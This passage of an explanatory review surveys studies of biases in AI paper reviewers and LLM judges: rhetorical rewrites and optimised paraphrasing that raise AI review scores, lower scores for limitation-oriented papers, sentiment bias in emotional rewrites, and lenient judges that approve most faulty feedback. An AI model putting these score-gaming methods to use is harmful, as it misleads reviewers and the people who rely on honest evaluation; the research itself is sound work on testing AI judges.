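In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how novelty claims affect AI reviewers' scores. They chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, aiming for an even spread of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper twelve times, each time strengthening or weakening one of six aspects of its presentation. Five AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers under an ordinary prompt and a stricter one. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score on a ten-point scale.

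| Aspect of presentation | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the paper's stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

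Cautious novelty claims lowered ratings by almost twice as much as assertive ones raised them. Narrower scope also lowered ratings more than broader scope raised them. This pattern resembles the penalty for hedging, although the two experiments used different rewriting models and mostly different reviewers. The share of reviews with a rating of at least 6 was 12 percentage points higher for the assertive versions than for the cautious ones.

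In the last row, more sophisticated vocabulary and sentences had almost no effect on the average score, even though the reviewers included GPT-5 mini, one of the ChatGPT models behind the correlation between difficult abstracts and higher scores. This is a reason to suspect that subject matter, rather than difficult wording, explains much of that correlation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rewriting covered full machine learning papers, while the correlation came from abstracts in many fields.

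The stricter prompt told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't reduce the gaps between strengthened and weakened versions.

Scores differed greatly between reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals on average, while Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored them slightly above. The results also depended on which model did the rewriting. When a single rewrite strengthened all six aspects, the average gain was 0.38 points with Claude Opus 4.8 as the writer and 0.03 with GPT-5.5. An author who asks a language model to make a paper more persuasive may therefore not get a higher score.

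Here too, the rewrites may have changed the papers' claims as well as their wording. Li, Wang and colleagues instructed the rewriting models to preserve the findings, but their automatic check covered only structural elements such as citations, equations and image files. Tying a conclusion more closely to the tested settings can easily narrow the claim. Emphasizing a comparison more may also help a reviewer notice a real result, so part of the gain from that emphasis could be legitimate.

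The change in score also varied with a paper's initial score. Under the ordinary prompt, strengthening the emphasis on evidence raised the average score by 1.05 points for papers that an AI reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3, but lowered it by 0.19 for those first scored from 8 to 10. Much of this difference is probably chance, since a very low first score is partly bad luck and would tend to rise on a second review anyway.

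### Deliberate attempts to raise scores

In three further studies, researchers repeatedly revised papers using feedback from AI reviewers and kept the highest-scoring versions. The results therefore show how much deliberate effort can raise a score, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary writing choices.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, changed only the abstracts of 640 unaccepted manuscripts from five 2025 conferences. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the ICLR manuscripts, the average score was 4.2 for the originals, 4.6 after ordinary paraphrasing and between 5.2 and 6.4 after optimised paraphrasing, depending on the model that did the paraphrasing. Some of the small increase after ordinary paraphrasing may be chance, because Kaneko included only manuscripts that had received less than half the maximum score.

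Three annotators compared 64 of the optimised abstracts with the originals, scoring each pair 2 if the meaning was the same and 1 if it was partly different. Their average scores were 1.7 to 1.8, similar to those for ordinary paraphrases. The meaning was therefore largely intact, but with an average of 1.7, up to 30% of the ratings could be below 2, so small changes in meaning could explain part of the gain.

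Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, also changed only abstracts. They used 40 human-written papers rejected from ICLR 2025, 40 AI-written papers rejected from a conference for such work and 20 published articles from the journal *Nature Communications*. Some new abstracts kept the original meaning, some were fresh summaries of the paper and some exaggerated its contribution. A paper counted as a success if its average score over eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount.

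With the best of the three kinds of abstract, scores rose significantly for about 38% of the rejected papers. Among these, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Three attempts at the 5% significance level would produce at least one such rise by chance in up to 14% of papers, so chance alone can't explain the 38%. The average gains are harder to interpret because they leave out every paper whose score didn't rise significantly.

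Fresh summaries succeeded more often than exaggeration with both reviewers, so the gains did not depend on false claims of novelty. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments and the rest of the paper were unchanged. For the journal articles, fresh summaries succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini. The 5% is one article out of 20, about what chance would produce.

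Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, allowed changes anywhere in a paper except its experiments, figures, equations and numerical results. They used more than 500 unpublished preprints, with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini as reviewers. Scores rose by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

These gains are larger, but they reflect more than wording. The permitted changes included a longer analytical discussion and a new account of related work, which can both add ideas that a reviewer may rightly value. Changes of this kind raised scores much more than local polishing or better table formatting.

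Yang, Sha and colleagues also found that highlighting a paper's strengths reliably made AI reviews more favorable, while attempts to answer criticisms often made them less favorable. This may be because answering a criticism draws attention to the weakness.

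## Lower scores for papers about failures, risks and limitations

AI reviewers may undervalue papers that mainly expose a failure or risk. The main evidence comes from the simulated conference in *LLM-REVal*, where three recent models gave such papers lower scores than method papers with equal human ratings. However, the number of papers behind this result is unknown, and no experiment has shown that the critical subject causes the lower scores.

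### Comparison with method papers

In a later revision of *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues compared limitation-oriented papers with method papers that had the same human score. On average, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the limitation-oriented papers 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. These gaps are larger than the 0.28-point lead that machine-written papers had over human-written papers in the original simulation.

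Neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of pairs, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the gaps. If the score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 0.45 points with five pairs and 0.14 with 50. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.475 with five pairs, but would be unlikely to with 50. The agreement between the three models doesn't rule out chance, because they presumably reviewed the same papers. If the critical papers happened to have weaknesses that the human scores didn't reflect, all three models could have given them lower scores for that reason.

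Matching on human scores does not remove the error described earlier, in which papers from a weaker group are more likely to have reached a given score by luck. If half the variation in human scores is chance, this error could produce the full gap of 0.475 only if limitation-oriented papers deserved almost a full point less than method papers on average. A difference that large seems unlikely, so the error probably explains only part of the gap.

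### Papers that never reached the threshold

The suspicion that language models give lower scores to papers about failures, risks and limitations began with the first version of *LLM-REVal*, in which some human-written papers were rejected repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 51 of the 100 human-written papers and 22 of the 100 machine-written papers in the first round. A language model then revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to five cycles. Only 35 of the human-written papers went through this process, because the others had no source file available. All the machine-written papers passed within two cycles, while 5% of the human-written papers never passed.

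If this percentage is of the original 100 papers, it amounts to five papers. If five failures fell at random among the 57 resubmitted papers, all five would be human papers about 8% of the time, so the contrast with machine papers is weak evidence.

Li and colleagues noticed that the lower-scoring human-written papers often dealt with subjects such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). This observation is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis but doesn't test it, because a handful of papers selected for low scores will usually have something in common. A test requires new papers chosen by subject before anyone looks at their scores. The matched comparison in the revision comes closer to such a test.

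The table shows the average scores of the papers over the revision cycles. The acceptance threshold was 6.

| Version | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-4o | Qwen3 235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.49 | 5.66 | 5.80 | 5.67 |
| 1st revision | 5.67 | 5.50 | 5.61 | 5.67 |
| 2nd revision | 5.64 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 5.51 |
| 3rd revision | 5.53 | 5.76 | 5.31 | 5.64 |
| 4th revision | 5.74 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 5.63 |
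| 5th revision | 5.61 | 5.57 | 5.74 | 5.50 |

DeepSeek-R1's low scores are unsurprising, since its decisions determined which papers stayed in the simulation. The other three reviewers' scores are better evidence. They gave a different group of papers averages between 6.01 and 6.10, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 5.79, so some of its rejections were probably due to chance. But for the papers in the table, their scores largely agreed with DeepSeek-R1's low ones.

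That opinion may have been correct. Li and colleagues describe these papers as research that experts considered valuable, but ICLR's human reviewers had given them only about 5 out of 10, which isn't a strong endorsement, and ICLR had accepted just one. The AI reviewers' average scores were higher, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the AI reviewers used a narrower part of the scale.

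The lack of improvement is also easy to explain without an aversion to critical subjects. The revising model could change the text but couldn't run new experiments. A reviewer who objects that a paper has too few experiments or no new method can make the same objection after five rewrites.

The newer models in the revision of *LLM-REVal* differed more in their scores. GPT-5.5's average for the limitation-oriented papers stayed near 4.8 from round to round, but Gemini's exceeded 6 in two rounds, so not all AI reviewers persistently reject such papers. GPT-5.5 is also a generally strict reviewer. In the confidence experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, which used a different review form, it gave unmodified conference papers an average of only 3.55, so a 4.8 isn't in itself evidence of bias against critical papers.

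### Negative keywords in abstracts

Li and colleagues also counted negative keywords in the papers' abstracts, using a list of 51 words and phrases such as "failure", "risk" and "harmful". They compared the counts with the review scores and with a measure of sentiment (how positive or negative an abstract sounds).

The human papers with more negative keywords had lower scores, but their abstracts sounded more positive. The machine papers with more negative keywords had higher scores, and all the machine papers' abstracts sounded positive regardless of how many negative keywords they contained.

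The first version of *LLM-REVal* took these results to suggest that negative framing makes reviewers' bias worse. The human-written papers don't fit this interpretation, because those that sounded more positive scored lower. The machine-written papers show that the keywords alone don't lower scores.

A likelier explanation is that the same keywords appear in very different kinds of paper. The invented sentence "Current filters are vulnerable to attacks, and our method removes this weakness" contains three of the listed keywords, but its main point is that the method works. Machine papers may mostly use the keywords in this way, since Li and colleagues observed that language models tend to generate positive ideas, while some human ideas are critical. In human papers, the keywords may more often describe the main finding.

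The list is also a poor way to find critical papers. It includes "gap" and "challenging", which researchers routinely use in method papers to explain why their work is needed, and "sparsity", a technical property that many researchers try to achieve. Other entries are oddly specific, such as "amplify the exposure", "deep-rooted biases" and "cautionary tale", which suggests that the researchers took them from particular abstracts. If they already knew that those papers had low scores, their choice of keywords created part of the correlation. In the revision, they call the keyword analysis descriptive and make no causal claim from it.

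### How the claim changed

The first version of *LLM-REVal* named two primary biases in AI reviewers: a preference for the style of machine-written text and "an aversion toward critical statements". The revision claims more narrowly that papers on limitation-oriented topics receive lower scores, and it presents its explanation as speculation.

The two claims lead to different predictions. A reviewer averse to critical statements should also give a lower score to a method paper that harshly criticises earlier methods. Lower scores for limitation-oriented topics don't imply this, and they could have causes unrelated to criticism. The matched comparison supports only the revised claim. Anyone who cites *LLM-REVal* as evidence of a general aversion to criticism is relying on an interpretation that its researchers no longer assert.

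### A preference for new methods

The most obvious rival explanation is that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers that don't propose anything. The appendix of *LLM-REVal* gives an example, a sample review of a paper on whether language models make unfair predictions from tables of data about people. The simulated reviewers called the subject significant and timely, and one listed the evidence of social bias as a reason to accept the paper. They objected that the paper mostly confirmed known biases, offered little theory and proposed no new technique for reducing unfairness. It received an average score of 5.14 and was rejected.

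Nothing in this review suggests dislike of a critical subject, but it is only one example, and a model's written reasons may not be the actual reasons for its score.

A preference for methods can explain the gap in the matched comparison only if it is stronger in AI reviewers than in human reviewers. If human reviewers also deduct a point for the lack of a method, their scores already include that deduction, and matching on those scores removes its effect from the comparison.

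Studies of what reviewers write don't show that AI reviewers prefer original methods more than human reviewers do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three models mentioned an original method as a strength less often than human reviewers did: Llama 3.3 70B by 15.8 percentage points, GPT-4o mini by 14.3 and Qwen3.5 9B by 7.7. The other models were close to the human figure. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered 300 ICLR submissions matched by topic, found that human and AI reviewers both often raised concerns about the novelty of a paper's methods.

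In the same study, AI reviewers complained more often than people that a paper made too few comparisons with baselines, the existing methods against which authors test a new one. This may help explain the lower scores, because a paper that documents a failure may have no method of its own to compare, and a reviewer that expects such comparisons could mark it down for leaving them out. *PeerCheck* (2026), however, found "baseline" among the 15 most prominent keywords only in human reviews. The most prominent criterion in all three AI reviewers' comments was "theoretical", while people were more concerned with "methods". A demand for theory could also hurt a paper that mainly reports observations, as it seems to have done in the sample review.

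All these studies count what reviews mention, which may differ from what affects the score. A reviewer could mention novelty rarely and still give it a lot of weight. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that a preference for methods explains the whole gap, but it is too indirect to rule that out.

### Cautious wording

Papers about limitations may also lose points for cautious wording. Someone who reports that a model failed certain tests may be careful not to claim that it always fails, and AI reviewers penalise heavy hedging. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that cautious rewrites lowered scores by an average of 0.39 points across two AI reviewers, about the same as the gap in the matched comparison.

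Papers about failures, risks and limitations also have fewer favourable results to emphasise. In the rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, playing down favourable comparisons and making claims more cautious each lowered scores by roughly a third of a point on average.

But reviewers differed widely around these averages, and GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to wording than most. Averaged over both rewriting models and both review prompts, it took off only 0.11 points for playing down comparisons and 0.07 for cautious claims. Its score gap between limitation-oriented and method papers was 0.475. If limitation-oriented papers are about as restrained as the weakened rewrites, and method papers are like the originals, wording would explain less than half of GPT-5.5's gap.

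Wording could explain more of the gap if typical method papers resemble the strengthened rewrites. GPT-5.5's scores for strengthened and weakened versions differed by about 0.37 points when the rewrites changed favourable comparisons and 0.17 when they changed claims. Together, these differences could explain the whole gap, but only if method papers resembled the strengthened versions in both respects and critical papers resembled the weakened ones. Counting hedges, boosters and favourable comparisons in the matched papers would show how much their wording differs.

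### Preferences for topics

Papers with equal human scores can cover different topics, and language models score some topics higher than others. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) studied 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, scored each article five times for research quality on a scale from 1 to 4. Thelwall divided the articles at the median score and checked which words were more common in each half. The table shows some of the words whose frequency differed significantly between the halves when GPT-OSS-120B scored titles and abstracts.

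| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| infection | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Of the 15 journals, GPT-OSS-120B gave the highest average scores to *Viruses* (2.69) and *Cancers* (2.59), while *Healthcare* averaged 2.26. These results don't suggest an aversion to unpleasant subjects. But a paper about a deadly infection isn't critical in the sense relevant to *LLM-REVal*, because it doesn't expose a fault in anyone's technology or research. The study is better evidence that topics can receive very different scores for reasons unrelated to criticism.

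Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so the virus papers may simply have been better than the questionnaire studies. However, the two models' scores differed systematically on some topics, so at least one model must have a topic bias. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave relatively high scores to machine learning research.

Thelwall also describes an earlier comparison with human assessments in clinical medicine, which used departmental averages instead of scores for individual articles. ChatGPT-4o mini gave relatively high scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, and relatively low scores to studies of patients. One suggested reason is that such studies can be cautious by design and aim for robustness and benefit to society rather than originality. A careful test of an existing AI model has similar priorities, so it could also get a lower score, even if it found nothing wrong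 with the model.

### Limitations that authors disclose

An earlier paper, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024), compared human and GPT-4o reviews of 500 papers. The GPT-4o reviews were 4.5 times as consistent as the human reviews with the limitations that the authors had disclosed, and three other models showed the same tendency. An author who lists a paper's shortcomings may therefore see an AI reviewer repeat them as criticisms. This may seem to support the idea that critical content harms a paper.

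Ye and colleagues measured what the reviews said, not whether papers lost points, and the models they tested are now old. Their finding also concerns a paper's own shortcomings, whereas a paper about limitations describes the shortcomings of something else. A well-designed study of how a popular chatbot fails may have few limitations of its own. The finding could explain lower scores for such a study only if reviewers confused the two, for instance by treating the chatbot's errors as a weakness of the paper. None of the studies discussed here tested for this confusion.

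More recently, Yang, Sha and colleagues found that AI reviewers also often echo a paper's description of its own contributions instead of assessing the content independently. Method papers usually report an improvement, and an AI reviewer that repeats this claim may give a higher score. In that case, the gap in the matched comparison would come from a bonus for self-promotion rather than a penalty for criticism.

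### Tests with null results

A null result is a finding of no effect, for example that a new teaching method didn't improve exam marks. Reviewers who dislike disappointing results might mark down a paper for a null result even if the study was well designed.

The closest test with a language model, in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), is old and small, with only ten pairs of short abstracts. Each pair was written so that one abstract was clearly better. The model chose the wrong abstract in every run of the pair designed to detect a bias towards positive results, but it chose correctly in a pair about interpreting a null result. It was right on only four of the ten pairs, so it was a poor judge in general, and a mistake on one pair can't establish a specific bias.

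Elson and colleagues used a better design in an experiment with human reviewers, which Discover magazine described in 2020. Reviewers for a conference assessed versions of one invented abstract that differed in whether the result was statistically significant and whether the study was original or a replication. Versions with a significant result scored about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039), while replications and original studies scored about the same. The researchers considered the bias small and unlikely to affect acceptance rates much at that conference.

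The result of the matched comparison would be more surprising if human reviewers also undervalue papers about failures. Those papers would then deserve higher scores than humans gave them, and an unbiased AI reviewer should rate them above method papers with the same human score. Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers rated them lower. But exposing a failure differs from reporting a null result, since the discovery that a widely used model fails can be a striking positive finding.

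*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI reviewers may judge badly because the literature they learned from contains few failures. Lee hypothesizes that seeing more documented failures would help them detect faulty methods and implausible claims. This hypothesis does not concern whether they score sound negative papers too low. The paper presents no data, and Lee calls the hypothesis untested.

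### The missing experiment

A direct test would present the same findings in different ways. Suppose researchers find that a translation program drops the word "not" from 12% of long sentences, and that splitting the sentences first reduces this to 3%. They could write a failure report, in which the dropped words are the main finding and splitting confirms that length is the cause. Or they could present sentence splitting as a new method and the dropped words as the problem it solves. Both papers would contain the same experiments and results.

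If an AI reviewer preferred the method version to the failure report, it might like methods or dislike failures. A neutral version would help separate these possibilities. It could present the same two results as a study of how sentence length affects translation, without making a failure or a method the main contribution. A lower score for the failure report than for the neutral version would suggest an aversion to critical framing, while a higher score for the method version would suggest a preference for methods. All three versions would need a similar tone and amount of hedging, because otherwise differences in wording could explain the scores.

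Li, Wang and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They varied six aspects of presentation, but none of these changes would turn a method paper into a failure report.

The design that Leysen and colleagues used to study disclosed AI use would suit the purpose, with repeated reviews to measure random variation. With 150 papers, as in their study, and one review of each version, random variation would add a standard error of about 0.06 points to the average difference between two versions for GPT-5.5, and about 0.14 for a noisier reviewer such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Papers also differ in how much a new framing affects them, which would increase both errors, but a gap of 0.475 should still be easy to detect.

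The experiment could include only studies that contain both a failure and a remedy, since a pure failure report can't be rewritten as a method paper without adding new content. For those reports, researchers could adapt the test that Elson and colleagues used, changing the result while keeping the study design fixed. One version would report that a popular model fails a safety test, and the other that it passes. A reviewer asked to assess only soundness should give both the same score. An overall rating is harder to interpret, because an unexpected failure may be more important than an expected success.

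Human experts should review the same versions, to show whether people share any preference that the AI reviewers have.

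## Negative tone and reluctance to give negative verdicts

LLM judges strongly prefer neutral answers to emotional ones, and in some tasks they approve most of the faulty work they evaluate. Both tendencies are distinct from an aversion to critical subjects.

### Emotional rewrites

The CALM tests in *Justice or Prejudice?* cover twelve biases of LLM judges, including sentiment bias. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two correct answers to each mathematics or science question, one clear and one deliberately less clear. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion. The judges compared each pair before and after one answer changed tone.

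The six judges kept 65% to 80% of their verdicts after the rewrites, but at least 97% when they saw an unchanged pair again. They usually became less accurate when the clearer answer was the emotional one. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated the test with seven LLM judges, five of them released in 2026. It also tested eight typed decision models, which, like Jev in the study of disclosed AI use, return probabilities instead of text. It used the 150 pairs that had emotional rewrites. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer answer.

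| Judge | Original answers | Clearer answer made emotional | Less clear answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Median of eight decision models | 99% | 42% | 100% |

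Lukassen and colleagues also calculated how many more verdicts changed after a rewrite than after simply repeating the prompt. The difference was 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges and 24 to 39 for the decision models. These figures average over both kinds of rewrite. Making the less clear answer emotional hardly ever changed a verdict, because the judges had already rejected it, so making the clearer answer emotional had about twice the average effect.

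Newer judges are no better in this respect. By the same measure, GPT-4o changed 30 of every 100 verdicts, within the range of the 2026 judges. By contrast, swapping the order of the answers changed 21 of every 100 verdicts from GPT-4o but at most six of every 100 from any 2026 judge.

### Negative emotion or any emotion

A cheerful rewrite hurt an answer rather than helping it, which suggests that judges don't simply like positive language. The next table gives the share of verdicts that changed when the clearer answer took on each tone.

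| Tone | Median 2026 LLM judge | Median decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 44% | 33% |
| Sad | 75% | 69% |
| Angry | 80% | 62% |
| Fearful | 76% | 73% |

Judges therefore penalise emotional writing in general, and negative emotions more than cheerfulness. For the median 2026 judge, a negative tone changed verdicts more often than a cheerful one, by 31 to 36 percentage points. Only this difference could be a reaction to negativity rather than to emotion in general.

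Emotional rewrites reversed even confident verdicts, so the effect of tone isn't limited to close decisions, whereas the effect of length may be in some comparisons. In most of the other CALM tests, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

Some of this may not be bias. Both answers in a pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity. An emotional rewrite can easily make an answer less clear, in which case the other answer may be better. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict while others changed almost none. Differences between the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the LLM judges changed their verdicts. The rewrites that changed the most verdicts may have altered more than the tone, but nobody has checked this by having people judge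 the same pairs.

Some of the tones also conflict with the judges' instructions, which listed helpfulness as a criterion. One angry answer to a school mathematics problem begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The arithmetic that follows is correct, but a teacher could reasonably consider the answer less helpful than a polite one. If a judge were asked only whether the arithmetic was right, the tone would not justify a lower score.

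These results are weak evidence about limitation-oriented papers, which usually have a neutral tone. The CALM test used strong emotions in short answers, and the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. To attribute the lower scores of limitation-oriented papers to sentiment bias, researchers would have to show that these papers sound more negative than method papers with the same human scores, and that AI reviewers respond to such small differences in tone.

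### Qualities that go with preferred answers

A judge that dislikes criticism might also dislike answers that admit their own limits, and *JudgeProfile* provides some evidence on this. It covers 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, 21 judges said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as friendliness, without saying which answer was better. *JudgeProfile* then measures how often the answer with more of an attribute was also the preferred one.

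"Preferred" here means labelled as better in the dataset. The labels come from people in nine datasets, from other AI models in two and from a benchmark in six. The table therefore shows which qualities are associated with the labelled choice. The judges' own choices may differ, since the judges agreed with the labels only 66% of the time on average.

| Attribute | Coverage | Accuracy | Strength |
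|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 34.9% | 78.8% | 0.288 |
| Assertiveness | 48.7% | 64.9% | 0.149 |
| Friendliness | 40.6% | 64.3% | 0.143 |
| Enthusiasm | 39.6% | 63.0% | 0.130 |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 27.0% | 58.5% | 0.085 |
| Cautious framing | 37.8% | 57.5% | 0.075 |
| Hedging | 35.1% | 54.3% | 0.043 |

Coverage is the average share of pairs that were usable, meaning that a judge named the same answer in both orders. It was 27% for acknowledgment of limitations. Accuracy is how often the answer with more of the attribute was preferred in the usable pairs, so 50% would mean no connection. Strength is the distance between accuracy and 50%, written as a fraction. The table gives the median accuracy and median strength across judges.

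Answers that acknowledged more limitations were preferred somewhat more often than not, though by a smaller margin than assertive, friendly and enthusiastic answers. This is some evidence against a general dislike of self-criticism in the data that developers use to train and test judges.

It is weak evidence about the judges themselves. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted each judge's choices from all 87 attributes together and ranked the attributes by the size of their weights. Acknowledgment of limitations came 23rd, with a weight close to the average. The ranking doesn't reflect whether a weight is positive or negative, so it doesn't show whether judges rewarded or penalised acknowledging limitations.

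The accuracy figures are also only correlations. An answer that states its limits may also be more thorough, and people may have preferred it for that reason. Verbosity and conciseness both have an accuracy above 50% (58.7% and 54.7%) even though they are near opposites, which is possible because the usable comparisons for the two attributes come from different pairs.

### Approval of faulty work

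Leniency affects scores and verdicts on single texts. A judge that has to choose between two answers must reject one of them, however lenient it is.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured leniency in a programming course. It is the study behind *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models to give the researchers a standard for comparison.

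The judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). All of these models are at least a year old.

Overall accuracy can hide a judge's reluctance to give negative verdicts. Suppose that 90% of the feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback. It will be right in 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 89% of cases, while a program that approved everything would be right in 90%.

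Taking a majority vote among the 14 judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only slightly, from 17.6% to 14.8%. Treating feedback as invalid if at least four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8%.

A simplified calculation shows why a few objections are informative. If each judge independently objected to 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, a majority of the 14 would object to about 1% of the invalid feedback, while at least four would object to about 48% of it and to 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so these percentages are only illustrative.

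### The regression correction

The researchers also corrected for leniency directly. The principle is easiest to see with one judge. Let v be the true share of valid outputs, t the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and n the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The share that it accepts overall is

a = t × v + (1 − n) × (1 − v)

Rearranging gives the true share:

v = (a − (1 − n)) / (t + n − 1)

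If t = 0.96, n = 0.25 and the judge accepts 91.8% of a model's outputs, then v = (0.918 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.80. The model's real success rate is therefore 80%, almost 12 percentage points below the judge's acceptance rate.

The formula also magnifies errors because it divides by 0.21, so if the acceptance rate is off by one point, the estimate will be off by almost five. AICET's version uses regression to estimate each judge's two rates from feedback that people have already checked. With checked feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of human work, its largest error was 1.2%.

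This correction estimates how much of a model's output is faulty without identifying the faulty items. A developer can use it to choose between two models, but it doesn't help a student determine whether a particular piece of feedback is wrong.

### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with experts on a task with no simple right answer. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the research questions in recent preprints, and asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses from 1 to 9. The final data contained 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Three language models then received the same rating instructions.

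The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true.

Part of this pattern is a narrow range of scores rather than leniency. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 or 7 scores poor ideas too high and outstanding ones too low. Shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't fix this, because the scores would still hardly separate good ideas from bad.

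The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The averages were 7.30 versus 6.20 with DeepSeek-R1, and 6.67 versus 4.36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The authors did not rate their own hypotheses, so we can't tell from the study how large the difference should have been.

The "no" in the title also refers to null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Authors proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. This finding is about what models write, so it doesn't show that they would give a null hypothesis a low score if someone else proposed it.

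Not every model is lenient in every task. GPT-5.5, for example, was a strict reviewer of conference papers in the confidence experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The 2026 LLM judges in the CALM rerun were also good at noticing broken reasoning. They changed their verdicts in 89% to 97% of cases when a rewrite filled the better answer with nonsense but kept its correct conclusion. But these flaws were extreme. One rewritten answer used unicorn horns to calculate the price of a magazine. Subtle mistakes in feedback on a computer program are much harder to notice.

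### A lean towards "no"

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite tendency. They gave five language models profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. In the first experiment, the models responded to 210 statements about values, either on a scale from 0 to 10 or with yes or no. If ratings above 5 count as support, the models supported 74.5% of the statements on the scale but only 60.7% when answering yes or no.

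The second experiment used 213 news headlines that people had already rated for how positive or negative they were. On a six-point scale, the models rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive. When they had to choose between two neutral letters, one for positive and one for negative, the share fell to 24.6%. The scale ratings showed no significant overall bias compared with the human ratings, but the two-way choices leaned negative.

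The word "no" itself affected how the models classified headlines. When asked whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, the models classified 59.3% of the headlines as positive.

These results don't contradict the findings on leniency, because the models were imitating survey respondents, not grading work. The judges in *Beyond Consensus* also had two options, valid and invalid, and they overwhelmingly chose valid. But the results from Lu and colleagues are a reason to test the wording of a grading question. If a judge leans towards the word "no", it should be stricter when asked "Is this answer correct?" and more lenient when asked "Does this answer contain an error?" A developer can check this by asking both questions about the same answers.

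### A lenient judge that ranks critical papers last

A judge can be too generous to every paper and still treat critical ones unfairly. In a hypothetical example, a judge adds 3 points to the score each paper deserves, then deducts 2.5 if the paper is about a failure.

| Paper | Deserved score | Judge's score | Judge's score after subtracting 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure report A | 6 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
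| Failure report B | 5 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| Method paper C | 5 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Method paper D | 4 | 7 | 5.25 |

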